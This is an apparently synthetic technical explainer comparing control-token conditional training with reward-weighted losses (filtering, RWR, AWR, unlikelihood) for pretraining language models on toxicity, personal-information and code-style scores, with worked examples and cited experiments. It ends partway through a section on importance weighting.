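# Steering language models with control tokens or with reweighted training losses

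## What it means to train on scored text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the network until it predicts that text well. Web text includes insults, home addresses and broken code, and a network that predicts such material well can also generate it. Automatic scorers can find much of this material before training starts, and developers can use the scores in two families of methods. In control-token training, the developer puts a special token in front of each piece of text to mark its score, trains the model on all the text, and supplies the token for a good score when the model is in use. With a reweighted objective, the developer changes the training loss so that low-scoring text counts less, not at all, or negatively.

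### Predicting the next token

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of one. Write a document x as a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole document is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, so a network that predicts one token at a time can assign a probability to any document. The standard pretraining objective, maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), picks the network's parameters θ so that the training documents come out as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the negative logarithm:

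L(x) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it is part of a slur or of an encyclopaedia article, and the formula has no term for whether anyone would want the text.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code from GitHub, wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples. The experimenters wrote a subtly wrong solution, such as one with an off-by-one error, to each of 30 programming problems. They then gave the model a new problem preceded by three worked examples, either all correct or all buggy, and ran its answer against tests. The gap between the two conditions grew with model size, and a written instruction to produce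 correct code regardless closed only a little of it. As prediction, the buggy output is accurate, because files that start sloppily tend to continue that way.

The buggy prompts may have been strange inputs that threw the model off. The Codex researchers thought this unlikely because GitHub is full of such mistakes, but it is somewhat plausible. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models solved 41.1–54.9% of problems at the first attempt when they continued a clean partial program, but only 0.5–3.1% when the partial program contained a potential bug. That was worse than the 3.9–9.3% they solved when starting from nothing. The paper's explanation is partly that the models may overlook a small change in the code and fall back on common patterns.

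*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) links model behaviour more directly to the training data. The researchers took 16,899 single-statement Java bugs with their fixes, checked which version occurred in the public code corpus behind the tested models, and had the models complete each program from just before the faulty line. The models reproduced the bug more often than the fix throughout, and most often where the corpus held only the bug. In two of the three models compared, the per-token loss also shifted in favour of the version in the corpus. The shift was modest in StarCoder2-7B, for example, which gave the fix the lower loss in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the corpus, and the bug the lower loss in 56% when only the bug was. Exposure to the exact line can't fully explain why the models favoured the bugs, because the corpus held only the fix for 14%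 of pairs and only the bug for 7%. The bugs are also mistakes that programmers make naturally, which may be enough to make them probable.

### Reward functions and segments

A reward function R takes a piece of text and returns a number, higher when the text is preferred. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) builds three reward functions from existing tools. For toxicity, R is minus the probability of toxicity given by Detoxify, a classifier trained mostly on online comments, so a sentence rated 90% likely to be toxic gets −0.9. For personal information, R is minus the number of hits per character from Scrubadub, which finds email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers by pattern matching, and names of people, places and organisations with a trained recogniser. For code, R is minus the number of violations per character found by pycodestyle,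 which checks Python against the style guide PEP8.

All three scores only approximate what people want, some of them roughly. Code can follow PEP8 exactly and still compute the wrong answer, so the style task provides little evidence about the bugs discussed above. The personal-information rule lowers the reward for a sentence that names a head of state, even though the sentence reveals nothing private.

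The scores go to segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. Korbak and colleagues split documents into sentences before scoring them partly because the classifier, Detoxify, was trained on short texts. Scoring segments also lets the training signal fall on the sentence at fault. Suppose an article has 40 sentences, of which 39 have a toxicity of 0.01 and one has 0.95. The average is 0.03. A developer who judges the article by that average will probably keep it, including the toxic sentence, and a developer strict enough to discard it loses 39 harmless sentences as well. However, scoring segments separately can miss context. A remark may be offensive only as a reply to the sentence before it, and whether a line of Python breaks PEP8 can depend on earlier lines.

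### One toxic sentence, treated both ways

Suppose a forum thread in the training data contains the sentence "Anyone who believes that is a moron." and the classifier gives it a reward of −0.9. If the sentence is eight tokens long and the model assigns each token a probability of 0.1, the sentence contributes 18.4 to the MLE loss. The training step then makes it more probable in similar threads.

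With control tokens, the developer puts a token meaning "bad" in front of the sentence and doesn't change the sentence's weight in the loss. The model still learns to predict the full sentence, but as text that follows the "bad" token. The developer puts a token meaning "good" in front of the polite sentences in the thread, and starts generation from that token when using the model.

With a reweighted objective, the developer multiplies the sentence's loss of 18.4 by a weight instead of adding a label. A weight of 0.4 reduces the loss to 7.4 and shrinks the sentence's contribution to the gradient in the same proportion. A weight of zero is equivalent to filtering the sentence out. Unlikelihood training goes further by replacing the loss on the bad segment with one that lowers the probability of its tokens. Whatever the weight, the model learns a single distribution over text, whereas the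 labelled model learns one for each label, and the developer can choose between them by changing the label.

### Reasons to keep the bad text

One argument for keeping insults in the training data, even when the goal is a model that never insults anyone, is that the model needs examples of abuse to learn to recognise it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an experiment that mixed text from the message board 4chan into C4, a cleaned web corpus, in controlled proportions. As the share of 4chan rose, the base models grew more toxic, but simple classifiers reading their internal activations detected toxicity more accurately. After the experimenters steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic, up to a certain share.

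This argument does not apply to every kind of unwanted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained without medical text could still tell medical tokens from others. Its explanation is that unfamiliar material is easy to spot, while toxic text uses ordinary words in hostile ways, and a filtered model has seen only their harmless uses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Filtering out text related to biological threats gave lasting protection in its experiments, but filtering seems to work poorly against propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as toxicity or attempted compliance with harmful requests. The paper acknowledges that this distinction is speculative. If it is right, there is a good case for keeping insults in the training data but a rather weak one for keeping personal data, because the aim there is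 to prevent the model from learning facts such as phone numbers.

Training on scored text can also worsen a model's coverage of minority groups. Toxicity datasets contain spurious correlations between the toxic label and African American English, or mentions of minority groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models got worse at understanding and continuing text in African American English. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes coverage of topics (text about a group) from coverage of dialects (text by its members). A filter built on a biased classifier can damage both. Control tokens should help only partly, because they keep this text in training but much of it is labeled "bad", and generation from the "good" label will tend to avoid it.

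Korbak and colleagues also point out that the supply of high-quality text already limits language models, so every discarded document worsens the shortage.

### Where the two methods come from

Labelling text for a generator is older than today's large models. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, labelled 2.8 million sentences from film reviews for six properties, including length, sentiment and whether a professional critic wrote the review. Some labels came from crude rules, such as counting a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my". A recurrent network received the labels as an extra input at every step. Correct labels lowered its perplexity on test sentences (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) from 24.4 to 23.3, and flipping the label for personal voice raised it to 27.5. They also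 compared labelling with filtering by training separate models on only the sentences with the wanted properties. The separate models could predict better when there were few properties and plenty of matching sentences, but the labelled model did better as the number of properties grew and matching sentences became scarce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, applied the idea to a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 GB of training text. Most of their control codes named a source or domain, such as Wikipedia or a particular section of Reddit, rather than rating the text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proposes labelling pretraining code by quality and conditioning on the "high quality" label at deployment.

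Reweighting by reward has its roots in reinforcement learning, and its name comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands move its hand as desired with the least effort. Building on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997, they recorded what the arm did in each situation, then used regression to fit a controller to those actions, giving more weight to the ones that earned more reward. They passed the reward through an exponential because rewards can be negative and the weights must be positive. A simulated arm with three joints learned commands almost identical to the analytical optimum in about two hours of training, while one with seven joints took six hours and came less close. *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, by Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), subtracted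 the estimated reward for each situation from the actual reward, so that an action gains weight when it earns more than expected. The method also reused old data, and it did better than most comparable algorithms when it had to learn from a fixed dataset. A robot normally acts, refits and acts again, so each round of weighting works on the improved behaviour from the round before. Learning from a fixed dataset is closer to pretraining, because a text corpus doesn't change as the model improves.

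### How experiments measure alignment and capability

The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, calls a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user wants A, even though it can do A and can tell the two situations apart. A model that cannot do A is merely incompetent. Korbak and colleagues, who compared control tokens and reweighted losses on language models, measure misalignment more narrowly. They draw 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from a model, with no prompt except the "good" token if the model uses one, and score them with the same R they used in training. The misalignment score is the average negative reward, so lower is better. Because the same scorer is used for training and evaluation, the toxicity score misses whatever Detoxify misses. A model that only repeated the word "the" would presumably also get an excellent toxicity score.

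So the experiments need a second measure, for general capability. The main one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. With N samples x drawn from GPT-3, and π as the model under test, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ log [p_GPT-3(x) / π(x)]

and it is low when π gives high probability to the sort of text GPT-3 writes. For code, a 12-billion-parameter Codex takes GPT-3's place. Korbak and colleagues concede that this measure favours models trained as GPT-3 was, with plain MLE, so a method can lose ground on it without becoming less useful. They therefore add ordinary tests. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. HumanEval asks for working programs and counts a problem as solved if any of 10, or of 100, attempts passes the tests. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which each model gets further training first. It involves no generation, so it shows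 what a network learned from its pretraining text apart from what it tends to write.

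## How training with control tokens works

Korbak and colleagues call their version of control-token training "conditional training". A segment whose reward R is at least a threshold t gets the "good" token, and every other segment gets the "bad" token. In their code, *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (tomekkorbak, 2023), conditional training and plain MLE use the same loss class and differ only in the data.

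Most of the extra computation goes into scoring the corpus. The developer only does this once, because the scores can be reused in every later training run on the same text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adjusting a model after pretraining, requires scoring new output from the model in every run.

### A document before and after labelling

Suppose the corpus contains this short post:

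> The library now opens at nine on Saturdays. The council says the new hours are popular. Anyone who believes that is a moron.

Suppose also that the classifier gives the three sentences toxicity probabilities of 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.9. With the threshold from the toxicity experiment, the post becomes:

> GOOD The library now opens at nine on Saturdays. BAD The council says that the new hours are popular. BAD Anyone who believes that is a moron.

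GOOD and BAD each stand for one new entry in the vocabulary, separate from the ordinary words. The second sentence is harmless, but it gets "bad" because the threshold admits only sentences with a toxicity of 0.00056 or less. (The paper lists t as a positive number and compares it with R, which is never positive for this task, so the number must refer to the toxicity probability. On the scale of R, t is −0.00056.)

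### The model also learns to predict the labels

Write a labelled document as c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, where cᵢ is the label of segment xᵢ. The ordinary loss on this sequence splits into two parts for each segment:

L = − Σᵢ [ log p_θ(cᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁) + log p_θ(xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, cᵢ) ]

The developer wants the second term because it teaches the model what text follows each label. The first term trains the model to predict the label itself, which means predicting from the earlier segments alone whether the next one will be good. The model should give "bad" a very high probability after two insults in a forum thread, and a somewhat lower one in the middle of a dry technical manual.

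Predicting the labels adds little to the loss. If 5% of sentences are good and the model predicts labels from that base rate alone, each label adds 0.20 on average, whereas a 20-token sentence adds 46 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.1. But these predictions matter when the model generates text, because a model that has learned to predict labels will also write them.

### Generating after the "good" token

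To generate prose without a prompt, the developer supplies the start-of-document marker followed by "good" and samples from there. Without further changes, the model would finish its first sentence and then label the second, usually as "bad" because most sentences in the training data have that label. Korbak and colleagues prevent this in the toxicity and personal-information tasks by setting the probability of both control tokens to zero at every step.

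When both tokens are blocked, only the first sentence comes directly after a label, and the model has to write the rest in a format that was rare in training. Any remaining steering must come from the earlier "good" token and the clean text written since. For the style task, the procedure instead blocks only "bad", lets the model write "good" before each new line of code, and deletes those tokens afterwards. On HumanEval problems, however, the same models get a single "good" at the start, and both tokens are blocked after that.

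When there is a prompt, the label can go before it or between it and the reply. Korbak and colleagues put "good" before the prompt in their tests with adversarial prompts. The configuration of *hungry_saha*, the toxicity model they released, also includes a test that puts "good" between a provocative prompt and the reply. This second order is closer to training, where a label always describes the text right after it. If the threshold is strict, "good" should almost never come before an insult in the training data.

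### Unlabelled segments

The procedure leaves a random 1% of segments without a control token. Korbak and colleagues found that this slightly improved capability, measured as KL divergence from GPT-3, with a negligible loss of alignment. They conjecture that text from GPT-3, which contains no control tokens, is unlike the training data of a model trained with one before every sentence.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. The divergence measurement puts one "good" token in front of each GPT-3 sample and leaves the rest of the prose unlabelled. A model trained with a label before 99% of sentences should give all unlabelled sentence openings a combined probability of about 1%, which adds about 4.6 to the log loss at each sentence boundary. If every training sentence had a label, that probability could be far smaller and the loss far larger. The measure therefore probably still penalises conditional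 training a little for its format, unless the evaluation removes the control tokens before comparing probabilities. The code evaluation avoids this problem by inserting "good" before every line of the reference samples.

### Adding labels to a trained model

A developer can also add control tokens to a model after ordinary pretraining. The vocabulary then needs two new entries, each with an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. Korbak and colleagues follow Hewitt (2021) and set both embeddings to the average of all existing ones, plus a little random noise.

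The average is a sensible starting point because the models use the GPT-2 architecture, in which a token's embedding also determines its output score. Apart from the noise, a new token therefore starts with the average score of the old ones. The model exponentiates the scores to compute probabilities, and the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so a new token starts with a probability of at most about 1 in 50,000 (one over the vocabulary size). A badly chosen embedding could give the new tokens a large share of the probability and disrupt every prediction. Even with this precaution, both alignment and capability dropped noticeably during the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. A model pretrained with the labels from the start does not go through this transition.

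### Choosing the threshold

In the comments on Korbak and colleagues' LessWrong summary of the paper, a co-author said that "good" went to only about the safest 5% of sentences. The other 95% got "bad", so that label mostly marked ordinary text. The co-author added that models tend to produce toxic text after "bad", but not always.

Many of these "bad" sentences probably had toxicity scores below 0.001. For the filtering method, the experimenters kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, and the cut-off was an average toxicity of 0.00078. Differences between scores this low may reflect topic and tone more than hostility. If so, "good" partly means something like "dry and uncontroversial", which would fit the slightly lower diversity that Korbak and colleagues measured in samples from these models.

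A strict threshold still has advantages. Classifiers make mistakes, and an insult that wrongly scores below 0.5 is much less likely to score below 0.00056. With a loose threshold, nearly all text would be labelled "good", so generating after the "good" token would be close to generating from an ordinary model. Having little "good" data is also less of a problem for labelling than for filtering. Keeping only 25% of the documents meant going through them four times to reach the same number of training tokens, and keeping 5% would have meant 20 times. The labelled model trains on everything, so it can learn grammar and facts from the "bad" sentences and needs the "good" ones mainly to learn how they differ.

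Korbak and colleagues tested the choice of threshold by training models at several values, for both conditional training and filtering. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each threshold, then kept the threshold that did best on the misalignment score and on KL divergence from GPT-3. This gave them the strict cut-off for toxicity. The result is decent evidence for their setup, but they used Detoxify for both labelling and scoring, and a cut-off that suits a small model and this classifier may not suit others.

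In the other two tasks, t is zero, the highest possible reward, so a sentence is "good" if the detector finds no personal information in it, and a line of code is "good" if it has no style violations. "Bad" then means at least one detected fault, which is much closer to its everyday sense.

### Graded and numeric labels

Using only two labels discards much of the information in the classifier's scores. In the library post, the insult and the sentence about the council get the same token, although their scores differ by a factor of 450. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead mark how well a text satisfies each of several preferences.

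Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses graded labels to fine-tune a trained model. It scores samples from the model, sorts them by reward and divides them into equal groups, each with its own reward token. The model trains on all the groups with their tokens, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. It then generates new samples after the top group's token, and the cycle repeats. Because the groups depend on rank, the top token always has examples, and it comes to represent higher rewards as the samples improve. In conditional training, the corpus and threshold are fixed, so the meaning of "good" doesn't change.

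SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2023, labels an assistant's answers for several attributes, such as quality, humour and toxicity. People rate some answers, a second model trained on those ratings predicts scores for many more, and the assistant then learns to produce each answer from the question and the answer's scores. At generation time, the user can choose the scores, such as high quality and low humour. In a further round, the assistant generates new answers when given high quality scores, the second model scores them, and the assistant trains on these answers and their new scores.

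The label can also be a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied this to agents that play games or control simulated robots. Each time step in their training sequences has three items: the return-to-go (the sum of all rewards from that step to the end), the state of the environment, and the agent's action. At test time, the user supplies a target return and the network picks an action. Before the next step, the procedure reduces the target by the reward the agent just received.

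The paper's introductory example is finding a short path through a graph. The reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, and the training data consist only of random walks. Most walks are indirect, but some happen to take a short route from a given point and so have a high return from that point. A network that learns which moves go with which returns can combine these short routes into a shortest path, even if no walk in the data followed the whole path.

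There are two differences from conditional training. A return-to-go describes everything still to come, whereas a "good" token describes only the next segment. Chen and colleagues also apply the loss only to the actions in their main method, because training the network to predict the returns did not improve its performance.

A network can learn to ignore a numeric label. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) compared two designs. One adds the target value to the network's inputs, and the other multiplies the activations in each intermediate layer by an embedding of the target. The second design did better in both simulated environments where they compared the two, and they say this is because it prevents the network from ignoring the target.

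### Amplifying the label with classifier-free guidance

Once a model can predict text under both labels, a developer can push its output further towards "good" without any more training. The technique, classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation, where Ho and Salimans introduced it, and Sanchez and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. With "good" and "bad" labels, the guided probability of the next token x is

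log p_γ(x) = log p(x | bad) + γ [ log p(x | good) − log p(x | bad) ] + constant

where both predictions also depend on the text so far, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. At γ = 1 the formula gives back the ordinary "good" prediction. Above 1 it exaggerates whatever distinguishes "good" from "bad".

Suppose only three words can come next. After "good", the model gives "mistaken" a probability of 0.6, "naive" 0.3 and "stupid" 0.1, and after "bad", it gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With γ = 2, each word's new probability is proportional to its "good" probability squared, divided by its "bad" probability. "Mistaken" rises to 0.79, while "naive" falls to 0.20 and "stupid" to 0.016.

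Bayes' rule explains the name. The ratio p(x | good) / p(x | bad) is proportional to the odds that a segment is good once x has appeared in it, so the two predictions together can serve as a classifier, and the developer doesn't need a separate one during generation. Ho and Salimans replaced the "bad" prediction with one made without any label, which the model learned because they randomly dropped the label from some training examples. The unlabelled 1% in conditional training could serve the same purpose, although that is little data to learn from.

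Guidance roughly doubles the computation for each token, and it magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare words. Suppose the example had a fourth word with a probability of 0.001 after "good" and 0.00001 after "bad". With γ = 2 it would end up with about 6%, even though both probabilities are tiny and the difference between them may be noise. If the threshold is set so that 95% of sentences carry "bad", the formula pushes the output away from ordinary text as much as from toxic text, and a large γ would probably make the output bland or odd.

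### Asking for a level that the data lack

A model learns the meaning of a label from the examples that carry it. If a developer creates tokens for ten quality levels but no segment in the corpus reaches level 10, the model gets no training on what should follow that token. Its output after the token then depends on the embedding's initial value and any incidental changes during training. Numeric labels give the model some basis for extrapolating, since an unseen return of 110 is further along the same scale as 90 and 100, but the training loss doesn't constrain its output for such values.

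Kumar and colleagues hoped that their agents would generalise to higher rewards than any in the data, but acknowledged that they might not always do so. To reduce this risk, they drew targets from a distribution centred near the best values seen so far. With this approach, the agents' returns were fairly close to the targets. The agents also collected new experience after each round of training, so as they improved, the data could come to include rewards that had previously been unfamiliar. Quark has the same advantage, which pretraining on a fixed corpus lacks.

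Users of decision transformers generally set the starting return above the theoretical maximum to draw out better behaviour, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), so no training example can have carried the number they ask for. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how closely several such models match the requested return. They varied the target in steps of 100, ran each model 30 times per target, and consistently found a large gap between the return requested and the return achieved. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the decision transformer barely responded to the target. An unusually high request may therefore do little harm in some environments because the target has little effect on the model's behaviour.

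Their remedy adds a second network that estimates the total reward an action will lead to. During training, they randomly raise or lower the requested return and penalise the main network whenever the estimated reward moves in the opposite direction. The penalty reflects the rule that asking for more should never yield less, but it doesn't require the achieved return to equal the requested return.

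A level that exists in the corpus can still be unattainable in a particular context. An agent three steps from the goal can't get there in one, whatever return the user requests, and a sentence that has to finish quoting an insult has few non-toxic endings. In the graph example, the network also predicts returns, so at each point the user can request the highest return it predicts to be possible. A language model trained to predict its control tokens allows a similar check. If it gives "good" a probability of one in a million at some point in a document, its training data contained hardly any good continuations of such text, and forcing the token there is close to requesting a level absent from the corpus.

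## How reweighting the loss works

A reweighted objective uses no labels, so it can influence the model only through how much each segment counts in training. Let xᵢ be the i-th segment of a document. The general weighted loss is

L = − Σᵢ w(xᵢ) log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where w(xᵢ) is a number that the developer computes from the segment's reward. With w = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary MLE. Filtering, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR) each choose w differently. Unlikelihood training doesn't fit the formula, because it changes the logarithm as well as the number in front of it.

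### What a weight does to a gradient step

At each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The gradient of a batch is the sum of its segments' gradients, each multiplied by its weight w. A weight of 0.4 therefore shrinks an insult's contribution but doesn't change its direction, so the step still makes the insult more probable.

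So a positive weight never trains a model to avoid any text. Bad text becomes rarer in the output only because the probabilities of all continuations add up to one, and continuations with larger weights take up more of that total. For the same reason, the ratios between weights matter much more than their absolute size. Halving every weight is the same as halving the step size, and Adam, a common optimiser, cancels most of that change because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

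A segment's weight affects only the loss for predicting that segment. The segment stays in the context when the model predicts later text, and masks on individual tokens work the same way. If an insult has weight zero and the calm reply after it has weight one, the model can learn to answer insults calmly without learning to write them. Deleting the whole document would remove the calm reply from training along with the insult.

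### Filtering and reward-weighted regression

Filtering allows only two weights:

w(x) = 1 if avg R(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

Korbak and colleagues apply this rule to whole documents, where avg R(x) is the mean reward of a document's segments. *DataFlex* (2026), which presents a framework for adjusting data during training, credits Zhao and colleagues with formally describing all data selection as reweighting with binary weights.

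RWR replaces the cut-off with a smooth curve:

w(x) = exp(R(x)/β)

The insult with a reward of −0.9 gets a weight of 0.41 when β = 1, 0.91 when β = 10 and about 0.0001 when β = 0.1. The rewards for toxicity, personal information and code style are never above zero, so a perfect segment has a weight of 1 and every other segment has a lower weight.

Whether a given β is large or small depends on the spread of the rewards. The personal-information score counts hits per character, so a 100-character sentence with one email address has a reward of −0.01. At β = 1, the sentence's weight is 0.99, and the model learns the address almost as readily as under MLE.

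### Advantage-weighted regression and the value head

Adding the same constant to every reward multiplies every RWR weight by the same factor, which changes very little. Subtracting an amount that varies with the context does change the training. AWR replaces the reward with the advantage A, which is the reward minus an estimate V of the reward to expect at that point:

wᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ/β), with Aᵢⱼ = R(xᵢ) − Vᵢⱼ

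The reward is one number for the whole segment i, but V has a separate value for each token j in it.

Suppose β = 1 and the insult appears in a thread that is already abusive, so V is −0.7. Its advantage is −0.2 and its weight is 0.82. In a polite thread, where V is −0.01, the same insult has a weight of 0.41. A civil sentence with a reward of −0.01 in the abusive thread has a weight of 1.99, which is more than RWR could give it. AWR therefore emphasises text that is better than its surroundings. That seems useful for a model that should stay civil with rude users, but it also means that AWR downweights insults less in the places where they are most common.

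The estimates come from a value head, a single linear layer that Korbak and colleagues attach to the top of the language model. It converts the network's internal state at each token into one number. The head shares all the other layers with the language model, and the two train together on the loss

L = − α Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ log p_θ(xᵢⱼ | earlier text) + (1 − α) Σᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − R(xᵢ))²

The first term is the weighted prediction loss, the second is the squared error of the value estimates, and α sets the balance between them. The squared error has no exponential weight, so a segment whose prediction loss has a very low weight still trains the shared layers to recognise it as bad. This may recover a little of the information lost through the low weight. However, the value estimates also use some of the network's capacity.

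Peng and colleagues capped the weights because they occasionally became large enough to make the gradients explode. Toxicity rewards lie between −1 and 0. If the estimates also stay in that range, the largest possible weight is 2.7 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Unlikelihood and negative weights

A developer could give bad text a negative weight to make it less probable. With w = −1, the loss on a token becomes log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. Training could then keep lowering the total loss by making a few bad tokens ever less probable, even if the model got worse at predicting the rest of the text.

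Unlikelihood training avoids this by using −log(1 − p) for each token in a bad segment. This loss is zero when p is zero and grows as p approaches one. The full objective is

L = − Σ_good log p_θ(xᵢ | earlier text) − α Σ_bad Σⱼ log(1 − p_θ(xᵢⱼ | earlier text))

where the first sum covers segments with rewards above the threshold t and the second covers the rest. Here α sets the strength of the unlikelihood term and has nothing to do with the α in AWR.

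Negative weights and unlikelihood differ in how hard they push down a token's raw score, which the network converts into a probability p. The derivative of the negatively weighted loss, +log p, with respect to that score is 1 − p, while the derivative of the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), is p. As the token becomes less likely, the push from the negative weight grows and the push from unlikelihood shrinks. At a probability of 0.001, the two pushes are 0.999 and 0.001.

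As a side effect, unlikelihood can push ordinary words down harder than insults. Suppose that in "Anyone who believes that is a moron", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.5 and "moron" a probability of 0.01. Unlikelihood then pushes "is" down 50 times as hard as "moron". Good segments push ordinary words back up, but that may not be enough if a strict threshold puts most of the corpus in the bad group.

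### The trade-off that β controls

Suppose a corpus has 100 segments of equal length, with 5 good segments (R = 0) and 95 bad ones (R = −1). RWR weights each good segment by 1 and each bad segment by exp(−1/β). The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted segments that would carry as much information.

At β = 1, each bad segment has a weight of 0.368. The weights add up to 39.9 and their squares to 17.9, so the effective sample size is 39.9²/17.9, or about 89. Little information is lost, but the good segments make up only 5/39.9, or 12.5%, of the total weight, so the model still learns mostly from bad text. At β = 0.1, the good segments account for 99.9% of the weight, but the effective sample size is only about 5.

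| Method | Weight of a bad segment | Good segments' share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 1 | 5% | 100 |
| RWR, β = 10 | 0.905 | 5.5% | 99.9 |
| RWR, β = 1 | 0.368 | 12.5% | 89 |
| RWR, β = 0.5 | 0.135 | 28% | 47 |
| RWR, β = 0.25 | 0.018 | 74% | 9 |
| RWR, β = 0.1 | 0.00005 | 99.9% | 5 |
| Filtering | 0 | 100% | 5 |

RWR thus ranges from close to MLE to close to filtering, and no setting gives the benefits of both. For the good segments to hold even half the weight, β has to be about 0.34, which gives an effective sample size of 19.

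A small effective sample makes the gradient estimate noisier. If the segments' gradients vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of their weighted average is inversely proportional to the effective sample size. If the effective sample size falls from 100 to 5, the variance becomes 20 times as large and the typical error about 4.5 times as large.

A larger batch can reduce this noise, but with a fixed number of training tokens it also means fewer steps. For the toxicity task, Korbak and colleagues chose a batch size of 1,024 for RWR and AWR after tuning, and 64 for the other methods. For RWR, noise from unequal weights is unlikely to be the main reason for the larger batch, because at their setting of β = 1 the weights range only from 0.37 to 1, and the effective sample size is at least 79% of the actual sample size.

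Reweighting also reduces how much the model learns, and a larger batch doesn't help with that. At β = 0.1, the network uses full compute to process the 95 bad segments but learns almost nothing from predicting them. In a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens, the size of Korbak and colleagues' training set, an effective share of 5% would be about 165 million tokens. Besides the insults, the model would lose most of the grammar and facts in the other 95%.

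RWR removes less weight from real toxicity data than from the example. Most web sentences have toxicity scores near zero, so RWR barely reduces their weight. Even at β = 0.1, a score of 0.001 gives a weight of 0.99. RWR removes much of the corpus's total weight only when a large part of the corpus scores worse than the best part by an amount that is large relative to β.

### Why labels should lose less

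Kumar and colleagues argue that conditioning on the reward avoids this problem. They expected training without weights to have lower variance, because exponential weights reduce the effective sample size when many examples have low rewards.

Their derivation starts with the same exponential as RWR. Let τ be an agent's run and Z its total reward. Reweighting the data by exp(Z/β) gives a distribution proportional to p(τ, Z) exp(Z/β). They split it into two parts:

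p(τ | Z) and p(Z) exp(Z/β)

The exponential depends only on Z, so it cancels out of the first part, and the network can learn p(τ | Z) from all the data with equal weights. The preference for high rewards affects only the second part, which determines the reward to request. In the 100-segment example, a labelled model trains on every segment with weight 1, and the developer applies the preference later by supplying the "good" token.

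How much this helps depends on how much of what the model learns from text with one label also applies to text with the other. A network with separate parameters for each label would have only 5 segments to learn good text from, just as it would after filtering. A real network shares almost all its parameters between labels, so it should lose much less, although it still has only 5 examples of what makes good text different.

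Kumar and colleagues combined labels with exponential weights and found that sample efficiency improved in some cases. The weights reduced the effective sample size, but this was not a problem on their robot benchmarks. Developers can therefore use weights and labels together, and those with plenty of data may be able to tolerate the smaller effective sample size that comes with some weighting.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also combine the two and bound the error in the gradient. With high confidence, the expected squared difference between the gradient from reweighted data and the gradient from an ideal set of expert runs is at most the sum of three terms. The first grows when the weights favour rewards with few examples. The second is a constant divided by the effective sample size, although they write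 this term as a divergence between the weighted and original data. The third measures how far the weighted data remain from the ideal. Stronger weights reduce the third term and usually increase the other two.

Their experiments suggest that smooth weights can work better than a hard cut-off. All the models in this comparison were conditioned on the reward and trained with a penalty that kept them close to the data when the requested reward was unusually high. The average score over nine robot datasets was 73.1 without weights, 76.5 with smooth weights and 71.8 when they kept only the best 10% of runs. Without the penalty, however, smooth weights lowered the average from 64.6 to 61.7, so their benefit depends on the penalty.

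### Whether weights still matter in large networks

Importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight, can lose its effect in large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

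The networks had also learned similar boundaries. Differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs for each weighting, which probably raises it somewhat.)

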